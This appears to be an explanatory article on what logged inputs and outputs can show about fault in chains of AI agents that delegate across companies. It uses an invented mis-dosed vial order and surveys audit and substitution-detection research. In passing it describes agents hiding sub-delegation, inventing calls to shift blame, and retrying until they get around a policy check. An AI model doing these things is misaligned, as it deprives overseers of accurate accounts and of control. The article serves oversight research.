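# What input-output records can and cannot show about responsibility in chains of opaque AI agents

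## What is recorded when one agent hands work to another

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over several steps, calling software tools and looking things up. Agents can give work to other agents. A hospital's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent to place an order, and the supplier's agent might ask a third company's agent to check the stock. The agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that accepts it is the delegate. A hop is one handover and the reply to it.

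When a chain like this produces a bad result, somebody has to work out who was responsible. The companies involved can rarely read each other's internal logs, but they can usually keep a boundary record, which stores the inputs and outputs of each known hop, with sender, receiver and time, and nothing from inside the agents. These records won't show everything investigators want to know. How much they show depends first on what passes between the agents. The most detailed public description of these exchanges is a protocol that Google started.

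### Delegation under the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other, hand over tasks and return results over the web. *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), gives its history. Google released the protocol in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 of the specification was frozen on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data.

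It is less clear how many companies use A2A. The project's announcement of the move, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), counts more than 150 organisations as backers and mentions production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. But a company can back a standard without using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that 5 of 22 AI firms were using it in November. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol but describes its usage as low and says that state-of-the-art work with several agents mostly runs on a single machine. Long chains across company lines are probably rarer today than the list of backers suggests. A2A is useful here mainly because its documents set out, field by field, what information one company's agent receives about another's.

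The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines four kinds of object involved in a delegation. The first is the Agent Card, a file that the delegate's operator publishes with the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it accepts work, the login methods it supports and a list of its skills. A delegator reads the card to decide whether to send a Message, which has an identifier and one or more parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data. The delegate may answer a simple request with another Message. For anything longer, it opens a Task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that changes as the work goes on. The delegate returns the Task's output as an Artifact, such as a document or an order confirmation.

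A Task can be in one of nine states. SUBMITTED and WORKING mean that the work is under way. INPUT_REQUIRED means that the delegate has stopped to ask for more information, and AUTH_REQUIRED means that it has stopped because it needs a credential or an approval. COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED and REJECTED are final states, and UNSPECIFIED means that the state is unknown. The delegate sets the state, so COMPLETED means that the delegate reported finishing successfully, whether or not anyone on the delegator's side checked the result.

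By design, none of these objects describes how the delegate did the work. One of the specification's guiding principles is "Opaque Execution," which means that agents cooperate based on declared abilities and exchanged information, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations." From here on, an opaque agent is one whose model, memory, tools and intermediate steps the other parties cannot see.

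A protocol built around opaque agents lets a company offer its agent to strangers without handing over its prompts, customer data or code, and the strangers don't have to run the same software. Much of this delegation would not happen without some tolerance for opacity. Engineers at the cloud data company Eon, for example, wanted customers to be able to plug in their own agents, whose source code Eon would never see. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, this requirement ruled out a custom-built connection.

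The design also provides for chains, in which an agent that serves one Task acts as the client in another. Version 1.0 has a procedure for passing a request for authorisation back up the chain. Neither the Agent Card nor the Task has a dedicated field for a delegate to name the further agents it uses, but a delegate could put the names in the free-form metadata field of the Task or the Artifact if its operator chose to.

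### What the boundary record holds and omits

Every A2A Task has a "history" field, but under the specification the serving agent determines which Messages stay in it, so the field is not a full transcript of the exchange. Messages from before the Task opened may be missing, and a client that loses its connection and reconnects may never receive some of the status messages sent in between. A delegator that wants a complete record of its own hop therefore has to do its own logging as the exchange happens, because a history fetched afterwards contains only what the delegate kept.

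Sender and time also take some work to establish. A Message has a "role" that marks it as coming from the client or the serving agent, but it doesn't name either. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that the payloads carry no user or client identity because the login at the web-connection level establishes it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists no timestamp field for a Message or an Artifact, though the status of a Task can have one. To get a usable boundary record, a company therefore combines these objects with its own connection logs.

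| Item | In the delegator's boundary record? |
|---|---|
| Text of the instruction and of the reply | Yes, if the delegator logs its own traffic |
| Sender and receiver | Yes, from login and connection data |
| Time of each message | Yes, from the delegator's own clock |
| Task states, including any pause for a question | Yes, as the delegate reported them |
| The delegate's Agent Card on that day | Only if the delegator saved a copy |
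| The delegate's system prompt, memory and retrieved documents | No |
| The delegate's model version, tool results and random draws | No |
| Further agents that the delegate called | No, unless the delegate reports them |

The delegate's internal state is whatever shaped its output without crossing the boundary, namely the system prompt, memory, documents, model version, tool results and random draws. The version number on the Agent Card does not identify that state, because the operator chooses it for the agent as a whole and the specification does not tie it to a particular model or prompt.

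Eon ran into the omissions in ordinary use. Its assistant passes questions to about twenty specialist agents inside one service. When three specialists had to move out of that service, the engineers connected them through A2A (the older version 0.3). They found that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough about an answer's origins for a second person to check it. They put the identity into an identifier meant for grouping related tasks, and wrote an extension for the origins. They would choose A2A again, but they point out that the identity fix works because Eon owns both ends of the connection. Two separate companies would have to negotiate something similar before the first order went through, and so would every pair in a longer chain.

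### Trace identifiers, the traceability extension and signatures

A2A can use a standard method for following one request through many programs. The first program gives the request a trace identifier and sends it in a header, a line of technical information that accompanies a web request but is separate from its content. Each program that handles the request writes the identifier into its log and forwards it with any further calls. A second identifier marks the individual operation. Someone who holds all the logs can collect every entry with the same trace identifier and rebuild the sequence of calls. Google's guidance is that A2A clients and servers "should" pass these identifiers on in the `traceparent` and `tracestate` headers. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason.

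The weakness of this method is that it requires access to all the logs. aion, a vendor with its own extension for these headers, describes the flow of trace data down the chain as one-way. Servers should not return trace data in their responses, and records are matched in shared logging systems. This works inside one company, but two companies usually have no shared logging system, so the delegator has no logs from the other company in which to look up the identifier it sent. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, reports that builders complain about this even when no partner is hostile or secretive, since a request may cross from A2A into tool servers and gateways that each keep separate traces.

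The optional traceability extension is a more ambitious tool. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) present it in *A2A Extensions* as a way to track interactions and diagnose faults. An agent that supports it returns a log called a ResponseTrace, in which each step is either a ToolInvocation (a call to a function or an outside service) or an AgentInvocation (a call to another agent). If that other agent also supports the extension, its trace can nest inside the first, and so on for any agents it calls. Stephens and colleagues call the result a complete, end-to-end view of the workflow.

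That holds if every agent in the chain supports the extension and reports everything. The delegate writes its own ResponseTrace, and the delegator has no independent list of calls to compare it with. An AgentInvocation in the trace is decent evidence of a further agent, because a delegate has little reason to invent one, though it might do so to shift blame. If none appears, either there was no further agent or the delegate left it out. The extension helps most with honest delegates whose operators don't object to disclosure. These may well be the majority, but their operators might also have provided the information if asked.

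At least one person has tried to take delegation traceability to a general standards body. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, to hold an exploratory session, which can precede a working group. The request dates from 22 May 2026, and its status changed to "Declined" on 6 July. The refusal applied only to that session, and someone may try again, but the request did not lead to a working group on delegation traceability.

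Signatures are the other common suggestion. A digital signature on a message proves that the holder of a particular key sent exactly these bytes, but not that the content is true or that the sender disclosed everything that mattered. In A2A 1.0, only the Agent Card has a field for signatures, so if two companies' logs of the Messages and Artifacts they exchanged disagree, the protocol provides no signed copy to settle the dispute. Even for the card, Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

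### The vial order

In an invented case, a clinic's agent, A, writes to a distributor's agent, B: "Order 500 vials of drug X, the usual strength, by Friday." B opens a Task, which reaches COMPLETED, and returns an Artifact: "Ordered: 500 vials, 10 mg/ml." The clinic needed 1 mg/ml. The vials arrive at ten times that strength, and a patient is harmed.

Suppose the record is as good as a boundary record gets. Both companies logged the exchange, the logs agree to the letter, and both sides signed their messages. A history is everything that actually happened in a run, recorded or not, and at least four histories fit this record:

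1. B looked up the clinic's past orders in its memory and misread them. The usual strength was there, 1 mg/ml, and B came away with 10.
2. B passed the lookup to another company's agent, C, without telling A. C made the mistake, and B repeated it. Passing on some or all of a task in this way is undisclosed sub-delegation.
3. A catalogue that both A and B consult listed the wrong strength for the clinic's standing order. B read it correctly. A, checking the confirmation against the same catalogue, found nothing amiss.
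4. B went by the clinic's last order, which was for 10 mg/ml. Another department had placed that order for a different purpose, and B had no way of knowing this. Going by the last order was a reasonable reading of "the usual strength".

The messages are the same in all four histories, but the fault falls on different people. In the first, the distributor's agent made a plain error. The second involves a company the clinic has never heard of and a distributor that kept quiet about it. In the third, the fault lies with whoever maintains the catalogue. In the fourth, a fair share of the fault may lie with the clinic, whose agent wrote "the usual strength" when it could have written a number.

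If B supports the traceability extension and reports its call to C, the clinic can distinguish the second history from the first, where B did the lookup alone. If B supports the extension but omits the call, its trace may look the same in both histories. C's logs might contain a trace identifier, but the clinic can't search them because it doesn't know that the company running C exists.

The record still shows that A gave no strength in figures, that B did not stop to ask for one, and that B's confirmation stated 10 mg/ml in plain text where A could read it. The record settles these points because they hold in every history that fits it. The answers to other questions depend on which of those histories is true.

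An investigator at the clinic would first ask who sent what, and then who else took part. Both are questions of attribution, which means establishing which party sent, did or answered for something. The investigator would next look for the error's origin, which is the event that introduced the wrong strength rather than the confirmation in which it became visible. The last question would be why the error happened. Answering it requires an explanation, meaning an account of the failure that includes what would have prevented it.

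## When a record can answer a question and when it cannot

The four histories of the vial order suggest a general test for whether a record can answer a question. Let H be the set of histories that could have happened, and let g map each history h in H to the record g(h) that it leaves. For a boundary record, g keeps only the logged exchanges. An investigator who holds a record r knows only that the true history is one of those with g(h) = r. A question q can be answered from r only if it has the same answer in every history h with g(h) = r. If two histories leave the same record but differ in their answer to q, the record cannot show which answer is right.

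Computer science has long used this test. In Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a processor knows a fact exactly if the fact holds at every point that the processor cannot distinguish from the actual one. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) puts it more plainly, calling a machine's local state "ample evidence" for a fact if the fact holds wherever that state can occur. Here the investigator replaces the processor, and the record replaces the local state.

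### Five questions about the vials

| History | Who confirmed the order? | What did the confirmation state? | Did another agent take part? | Where did the error enter? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B misread its memory | B | 500 vials, 10 mg/ml | No | B's lookup | B misread a correct entry |
| 2. B passed the lookup to C | B | 500 vials, 10 mg/ml | Yes, C | C's lookup | C made a mistake and B repeated it |
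| 3. The catalogue was wrong | B | 500 vials, 10 mg/ml | No | The catalogue | A and B relied on the same wrong entry |
| 4. B went by the last order | B | 500 vials, 10 mg/ml | No | A's wording, or B's reading of it | "The usual strength" fitted two different orders |
| Same in all four? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The first two columns are constant and the other three are not. The table is better evidence for its "No" entries than for its "Yes" entries, because two histories that disagree are enough to show that the record cannot answer a question, while a "Yes" has to hold in every history that fits the record, including ones nobody has thought of. If a thief had stolen B's login details and sent the confirmation, the record would look the same, but the first column would no longer be constant. The clinic can therefore say that B confirmed the order only if it can rule out theft on other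 grounds.

Whether a record can answer a question also depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "Where did the error enter?" is different in each row, but the answer to "Had the error entered by the time B confirmed the order?" is yes in all of them. From the second answer, the clinic can conclude that checking the confirmation against the patient's needs could have caught the error. That may be enough to justify adding such a check, even though the clinic still can't tell whom to blame.

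### Why more of the same records do not help

Companies tend to log more after an accident. Keeping a second copy of the messages, or keeping them for longer, would not help the clinic, because the records would be the same in all four histories. Logs of the next thousand orders would have the same gap for each order. They might show a pattern, such as wrong strengths appearing only on Mondays, but the clinic would still need to know what B does differently on Mondays.

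Adding a new kind of field to the record helps if its value differs between histories that the existing fields don't distinguish. A list of B's calls, as in the traceability extension, would distinguish the second history from the others. A field identifying the document or reply from which B took the strength would distinguish all four. Either field helps only if B's operator fills it in truthfully.

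The same problem can arise inside a single company that keeps extensive logs. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers two tasks that the same agent works on during overlapping periods. Standard monitoring data contain the agent's tool calls and the causal links between them, but not which task authorised which call. The paper proves that at least two ways of assigning the calls to the tasks are valid, for example by trace identifier or by tool, and that both would produce identical data. It concludes that the system has to record the delegation while the work is going on.

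### Moore's experiments on machines

An investigator who could choose the inputs would learn more, but not everything. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied what experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal about the inside of a machine. In his set-up, as restated in *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996), the machine has a finite number of internal states. The experimenter feeds it a sequence of symbols, observes the output, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

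A short experiment can sometimes identify the state a machine started in. One example machine has three states and shows a 0 or a 1 at each step. If the experimenter enters a, a, b, the machine shows 0011, 0100 or 1000, each corresponding to a different starting state.

A record can't distinguish two possible starting states if they are equivalent, meaning that every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Calude and colleagues prove that merging all equivalent states yields the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. At best, inputs and outputs can identify that smallest machine. The paper also gives two ten-state machines whose inner transitions don't match, although each can reproduce all of the other's outputs. B working alone and B working with C could be such a pair.

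An experiment can also fail when no two states are equivalent. A hypothetical box has two buttons and a lamp that is off. If the box is healthy, the left button lights the lamp permanently and the right button breaks the box permanently. If the box is broken, neither button does anything. If it is oversensitive, either button lights the lamp permanently. Any two of these states can be told apart by pressing one button, but nobody with only one box can establish that it was healthy. If the left button is pressed first and lights the lamp, the box was healthy or oversensitive. If the right button is pressed first and the lamp stays dark, the box was healthy or broken. In both cases, pressing the other button reveals nothing more, because the lamp is now permanently lit or the box is now broken.

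Someone reading a boundary record cannot choose the inputs, as Moore's experimenter could, because A has already chosen them. If A had asked B which past order it was relying on, an honest reply would have been in the record. Language models also make random draws, which Moore's machines did not, so the same state and input can produce different outputs. A difference in output therefore does not prove a difference in state.

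### Rules that a log cannot check

Whether an agent obeyed a rule is also a question about its history. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against a log, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". The result of a check is comply, violate, or undecidable from the record.

Suppose the clinic's contract allows B to call its ordering tool only after a person at the clinic has approved the order. Checking compliance requires the times of the approval and the call. If the call came at 10:03, B complied if the approval came at 10:01 but violated the rule if it came at 10:05. If the log doesn't record the time of the call, and nothing else in it shows which came first, the outcome is undecidable.

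Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the last case. It states that a policy is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from the record of every step whose recorded fields could help to decide it. Logging more events without that field doesn't make the policy decidable, however many are added. Nian and colleagues say that the proposition is "not a deep result, but it is a consequential one." The proof takes two lines, because the paper defines a policy as decidable only if the record contains every required field.

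The definition is a little too strict. The clinic's boundary record never contains the time at which B called its tool, so the definition, read literally, makes the approval rule always undecidable for the clinic. But if the clinic approved the order before sending B the request, B complied no matter when it called the tool. If the approval came after B had truthfully reported the order as placed, B violated the rule. The rule is undecidable only when the approval came between those two moments. The test with histories gives the right result in all three cases because it checks whether complying and violating histories both fit the record. Proposition 1 gives the same results if "required" means that both kinds of history remain possible without the field.

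If a log's approvals field is empty, either nobody approved the order or the system failed to record the approval. The paper raises the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and suggests explicitly marking when each phase begins and ends, though it treats the problem as open. In its example, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a person has approved the new one. An auditor who sees only the final email in the log can't tell whether the agent simply sent a message or retried until it got around the check.

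The paper requires five things for a defensible audit: checkable rules, a usable record of the actions, coverage of the phases of the run, a traceable chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. Collecting much of this seems practical inside one company. A tool called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed log entry, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its entries covered the session and the agent that made the call, not the full chain of delegation behind them. The paper lists as an open problem how several companies that each hold part of a trace could reach a joint verdict.

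The paper also presents a scan that found 617 security problems in six open-source projects as evidence that today's agents are poorly equipped. This is indirect evidence, because a project can have security holes and still log the right fields. All of these measurements come from the group's own tools, which nobody has yet used to fully audit a deployed system.

### What survives when the logs are gone

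When a log is missing, the text that an agent wrote may still carry traces of its author. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments on this, and *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full. In these experiments, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it picks. An auditor who holds a register of the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks the places where the best match changes.

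The first experiment used texts that four to six agents had produced together. The method assigned 82–87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent, compared with 73–77% for the best content-only method and less than 33% for two general-purpose language models. The second experiment tested whether methods could identify the agent responsible for a failed run from logs without the agents' names, which the researchers had removed. Three standard methods were right in 0–4% of cases. After the researchers used the keyed signals to restore the names as far as possible, the same methods were right in 22–24%. That is roughly half to two thirds of their accuracy on intact logs, which was itself not high.

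These results fit the test because the keyed signal is in effect a new field hidden in the wording. The signal has to be there before anything goes wrong, so every agent must cooperate from the start. An agent like C, whose key is not in the register, would have no entry to match. If B rewrote C's answer in its own words, the text would carry B's signal. A confirmation as short as "Ordered: 500 vials, 10 mg/ml" leaves very little text to score. Nian and colleagues do not cover deliberate forgery or removal of the signal. Their method recovers the order of the passages in the text rather than who communicated with whom.

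*Auditable Agents* also states two limits on what can be recovered after the fact. If every log entry omitted a field and the surviving content holds no trace of it, no later analysis can restore it. A signature added later also can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

### Unrecorded, withheld or undefined

Sometimes a question can't be answered because nobody recorded the relevant field. B's random draws are a likely example. If B's operator didn't save them, the clinic can't get them even with a court order, and can only ask for better logging in the future.

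In other cases the field exists, but someone else has it. B's operator probably has a log showing whether B called C. The question then can't be answered from the clinic's record alone, but it can be answered from the two companies' records together. Investigators can seek access through a contract, a request or a legal order. They should find out early whether the log exists, so that they don't litigate for one that was never kept or give up on one that was.

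The third possibility is that the question has no single factual answer. In the fourth history of the vial order, A wrote an ambiguous phrase and B chose a reasonable reading of it. Even someone who knew every detail of the run could not say whether the phrase or the reading introduced the error without first adopting a rule for such cases. In the terms of the test, q has no definite value even for a fully known history. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for a similar situation, where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and holds that the harm can then be attributed only to the participating agents together.

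That framework also describes runs in which the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, and it treats this as a problem that better record-keeping can solve. This seems optimistic because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the same complete trace may support several causal explanations. For example, one agent may make a planning error, a second may act sensibly on the corrupted result, and a third may expose the defect when it runs a check.

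*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts read the full logs of 289 runs and marked each step that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that a failure often has several valid attributions, because experts differ on what the agents should have done. For example, one may expect a web search first, while another accepts starting from code. Some of the disagreement could also be oversight, since the longer kind of log averaged 33 steps and took about half an hour to mark. The figures suggest that people would still disagree about many steps even with complete logs, though they don't show that 56% of the marked steps have no correct answer.

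A rule can divide responsibility when the facts in a record don't determine how to divide it. *AUDITA* (2026), an auditing system for groups of agents, grades responsibility by a formula. When two causes would each have been enough for the harm, the formula assigns one half to each. People who prefer another way of sharing responsibility could accept every fact in the log and still reject this split. The system's tests also include a case with identical transcripts, only one of which belongs to a real cause.

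### Whether probabilities are enough

One could object that a question need not have the same answer in every possible history. Investigators, insurers and civil courts act on probabilities every day, so it should be enough to know that one history is much more likely than the others.

The difficulty is where the probability comes from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history given the record is proportional to how common that history is, multiplied by the probability that it would leave this record:

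P(h | r) ∝ P(h) × P(r | h)

Each of the four histories, when fully described, produces exactly this record, so P(r | h) is 1 for each. The record rules out every history that doesn't fit it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

We consider only the first two histories and assume that B and C each get one lookup in a thousand wrong. The odds are nine to one that B made the mistake if it passes 10% of its lookups to C, and nine to one that C made it if B passes 90%. The clinic's record is the same in both cases and doesn't include this percentage.

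The objection is right that the clinic can still make an estimate. It could audit a sample of B's orders, test B on lookups with known answers, or find out how often distributors of this kind use outside agents. If replies based on C's work tend to differ in style, the wording of the confirmation would also shift the odds, but the clinic would need runs of known origin to measure by how much. Data from many runs can sometimes also put bounds on the probability that one event caused another. All these estimates depend on information from outside the record, which the other side can dispute separately. If the clinic relies on B's own account of how often it passes work on, the estimate depends on B's honesty about the conduct in question.

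## Detecting that an agent passed its work on without saying so

The odds that C made the mistake depend on the share of lookups that B passes to C, which the clinic's record does not contain. The clinic may be able to estimate that share by testing B from outside for signs that are more common when someone else did the work than when B did it alone.

A delegator that sees only messages can look for four kinds of sign that B passed its work on. The wording or statistical patterns of a reply may differ from B's own. The reply may arrive unusually fast or slowly. Something unique that the delegator put into the task may turn up somewhere B had no reason to send it. B's reply may also contain information that could only have come from another party. Researchers have tried all four on other opaque services, including online advertising and paid crowd work.

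### Planted information that turns up elsewhere

Suppose the clinic puts a unique link to a dosage chart in every order. If a computer at an unknown company opens the link from the vial order, the text of that order has probably gone beyond B. If B's reply quotes a stock level that only C's customers can see, B probably got it from C or one of C's customers. Either sign would be evidence about a particular order, not just about B's habits.

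*Tracing Information Flows Between Ad Exchanges Using Retargeted Ads* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) applied both ideas to the advertising industry. Someone who looks at a pair of shoes in an online shop may later see an advert for the same shoes on a news site. To place this "retargeted" advert, an advertising company has to know that this person looked at those shoes and recognise the person when the news site's advertising space comes up for auction. If the company never saw the person in the shop, somebody must have told it. Companies often share this information directly between their servers, where the person's browser can't observe it, but the advert shows that they shared it.

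The researchers set up 90 browsers as artificial shoppers. Each visited 100 product pages in its own category of goods and then 2,250 pages on sites that carry adverts. A control browser visited only the second group of pages. They threw out every advert shown to the control browser, since shopping could not have caused it, and every advert shown to more than one shopper. Out of 571,636 images, they ended up with 5,102 retargeted adverts, delivered through 35,448 recorded chains of requests. Earlier methods, which searched web traffic for identifiers that one company was copying to another, would have missed 31% of the pairs of companies that this experiment found sharing data.

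Some of the apparent sharing between companies was between web domains with the same owner. In 15% of the chains, neither the domain that served the advert nor the one just before it had seen the shopper in the shop, which suggests that a hidden third party supplied the information. But when Bashir and colleagues grouped the domains by owner, the figure fell to 1%, as many of the cases involved different Google domains. They think that most of the remaining cases were labelling mistakes.

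The clinic could make the same mistake. The unknown computer that opened its link might belong to B's cloud host or to a security scanner. Even if the computer belongs to C, the opened link shows only that C received the text. C might have screened the order for fraud and had no part in the lookup.

### Crowd workers who used ChatGPT

Style is harder to use because the delegator needs to know what B's own work looks like. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had a good solution to this problem. They wanted to know how many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money, were passing their tasks to a language model. They paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. Other workers had summarised the same abstracts for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, so the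 researchers had 128 summaries that people had certainly written themselves.

They trained a classifier on these, the original abstracts and 320 summaries from ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. A general-purpose detector recognised only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The workers handed in 46 different summaries. The classifier marked 21 of them (46%) as ChatGPT's when the researchers required a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) when they required 98%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31–61% and 20–45%. As a check, the researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers typed everything without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human. The clinic has no comparable record of how B produced its output.

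A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), repeated the measurement with 161 workers on another platform, Prolific, and again found that about a third had used a language model. In its second experiment, with 720 workers, those who said they had used a model finished in 21.9% less time than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers made copying difficult.

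Response time is probably an even weaker sign for agents. Passing a task on adds a round trip, but C may be quicker than B at the task, so the clinic wouldn't know whether to look for fast replies or slow ones. Busy servers also cause delays. An unusual response time justifies little more than asking B's operator about it.

### Testing which model is answering

The best-developed tests of this kind check whether a service runs the language model it advertises. Many companies resell access to models. Their customers send text and get text back, and a reseller could save money by using a cheaper model for some or all of the requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents a test called IRIS that covers both partial and complete substitution.

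Let P be the distribution of replies from the advertised model, R the distribution of replies from the substitute, and ε the share of requests that the substitute answers. The customer then receives replies from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

An honest service has ε = 0, and a service that always uses the substitute has ε = 1.

In IRIS, the auditor asks the agent for random output, such as a series of coin flips or digits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each model deviates from randomness in its own way. The auditor first collects replies from a trusted source of the advertised model and from possible substitutes. A program turns each reply into 179 numbers that describe features such as how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on these numbers estimates the probability that a reply came from the advertised model. A reply counts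 as a "tell" if this probability is below a threshold, which the auditor sets so that replies from the advertised model rarely fall below it.

Let α be the share of tells among the advertised model's replies and q the share among the substitute's. The share among all replies is

p = (1 − ε)α + εq

If the auditor observes a share f, solving for ε gives the estimate

ε̂ = (f − α) / (q − α)

IRIS rounds the result to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

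### Proving the practice without settling the case

The same arithmetic would work for B and C if the clinic had the right numbers. Suppose that tells appear in 5% of the replies for which B did the work and 60% of those for which C did it, and that B passes on 30% of its tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, we would expect:

| | Tell | No tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B did the work | 35 | 665 | 700 |
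| B passed it on | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The clinic sees tells in 21.5% of replies, where an honest B would produce 5%. The formula gives (21.5 − 5) / (60 − 5), which is 30%, the correct share. If the clinic doesn't know how often C's work produces tells, q is still at most 100%, so the share is at least (21.5 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 17%.

Forty tasks are usually enough to detect the difference. If the clinic suspects B whenever it finds five or more tells in 40 tasks, it will wrongly suspect an honest B in about 5% of such tests and catch this B in about 95%.

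The clinic can prove that B regularly passes work on and still not know whether B passed on the vial order. Of the 215 replies with a tell, B had passed on the work for 180, so a tell in the vial confirmation would mean an 84% chance that someone else did the lookup. Of the 785 replies without a tell, B had passed on the work for 120, so the chance would still be 15% if the confirmation had no tell. Further tests would give the clinic more exact values for the 5%, the 30% and the 60%, but they would not show which row of the table the vial order belongs in.

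### How many queries the test needs

The number of queries depends on ε and on how often honest replies contain a tell. If they almost never do, a single tell is enough to raise the alarm. The chance that m queries produce no tell from the substitute is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor therefore needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries. With q = 60% and δ = 5%, that is 17 queries for ε = 30% and 100 queries for ε = 5%. The budget grows as 1/ε: when the share is six times smaller, the auditor needs six times as many queries.

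If honest replies sometimes contain tells too, the auditor has to show that tells appear more often than they would in honest replies alone. The excess is proportional to ε, while the random error in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. The number of queries needed therefore grows as 1/ε² for small ε. In the clinic's example, where 5% of honest replies contain a tell, 40 tasks are enough to detect a share of 30%, but detecting a share of 5% takes about 900.

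Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried this on 17 models accessed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They mixed replies from pairs of models themselves, so they knew the true share. For a typical pair, they could separate mixed batches from honest ones with about 64 queries at a share of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, so the number of queries grew in proportion to 1/ε. These figures come from a diagnostic that ranks batches by how suspicious they look. The audit intended for deployment fixes the honest tell rate in advance to guard against false alarms, and the number of queries it needs grows faster, in proportion to 1/ε².

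With 80 queries and a share of 30%, the deployable audit caught the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of honest cases. Its estimates of ε were off by about 0.04. When the auditor's library didn't include the substitute, the audit still caught the substitution 78% of the time but could give only a lower bound on the share. The 85% average covers the 218 of 272 pairs whose tells differed enough for the test to work. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, such as two from the same family.

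### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts instead of random digits. All good models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about the most obscure facts change each time. Between these extremes are questions that a model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while other models answer differently. KBF uses a trusted source of the model to find such questions, all with numerical answers, and stores the model's answers. It then puts the same questions to the suspect service and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones.

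Even the genuine model sometimes gives answers that differ from its stored ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. KBF calculates a cautious upper bound for this rate and flags a service only if chance is unlikely to explain so many differences. In tests on 16 models, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Another 28 such trials in September 2026, which included newer models, also produced none. Once the questions exist, one audit costs at most $0.67.

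Partial substitution is harder for KBF to detect. In simulations with stored replies, the substitute had to supply 15–34% of the replies for KBF to catch it 95% of the time with two rounds of questions if it was a budget model, and 22–55% if it was in the same class as the advertised model.

Fang and colleagues also ran IRIS on the 16 honest services, and it raised four false alarms, far more than 1.7% even allowing for the small number of trials. When they varied the instructions and settings around five of the models, IRIS raised 6 false alarms in 30 honest trials and KBF raised none. They suggest that the other tests react to changes in prompts and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The IRIS paper reports that changing the temperature alone hardly moved its estimate of ε, so the two groups partly disagree. Fang and colleagues were also testing a rival's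 method against their own. The issue matters a great deal for agents because each runs its model under its own instructions, and a test that reacts to the instructions would keep flagging honest agents.

### Measurements of resellers

The most detailed audit of the resale market is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It identified 17 resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. None of the resellers documented where its replies came from. The audit then tested eight models at each of three resellers by fingerprinting, which sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

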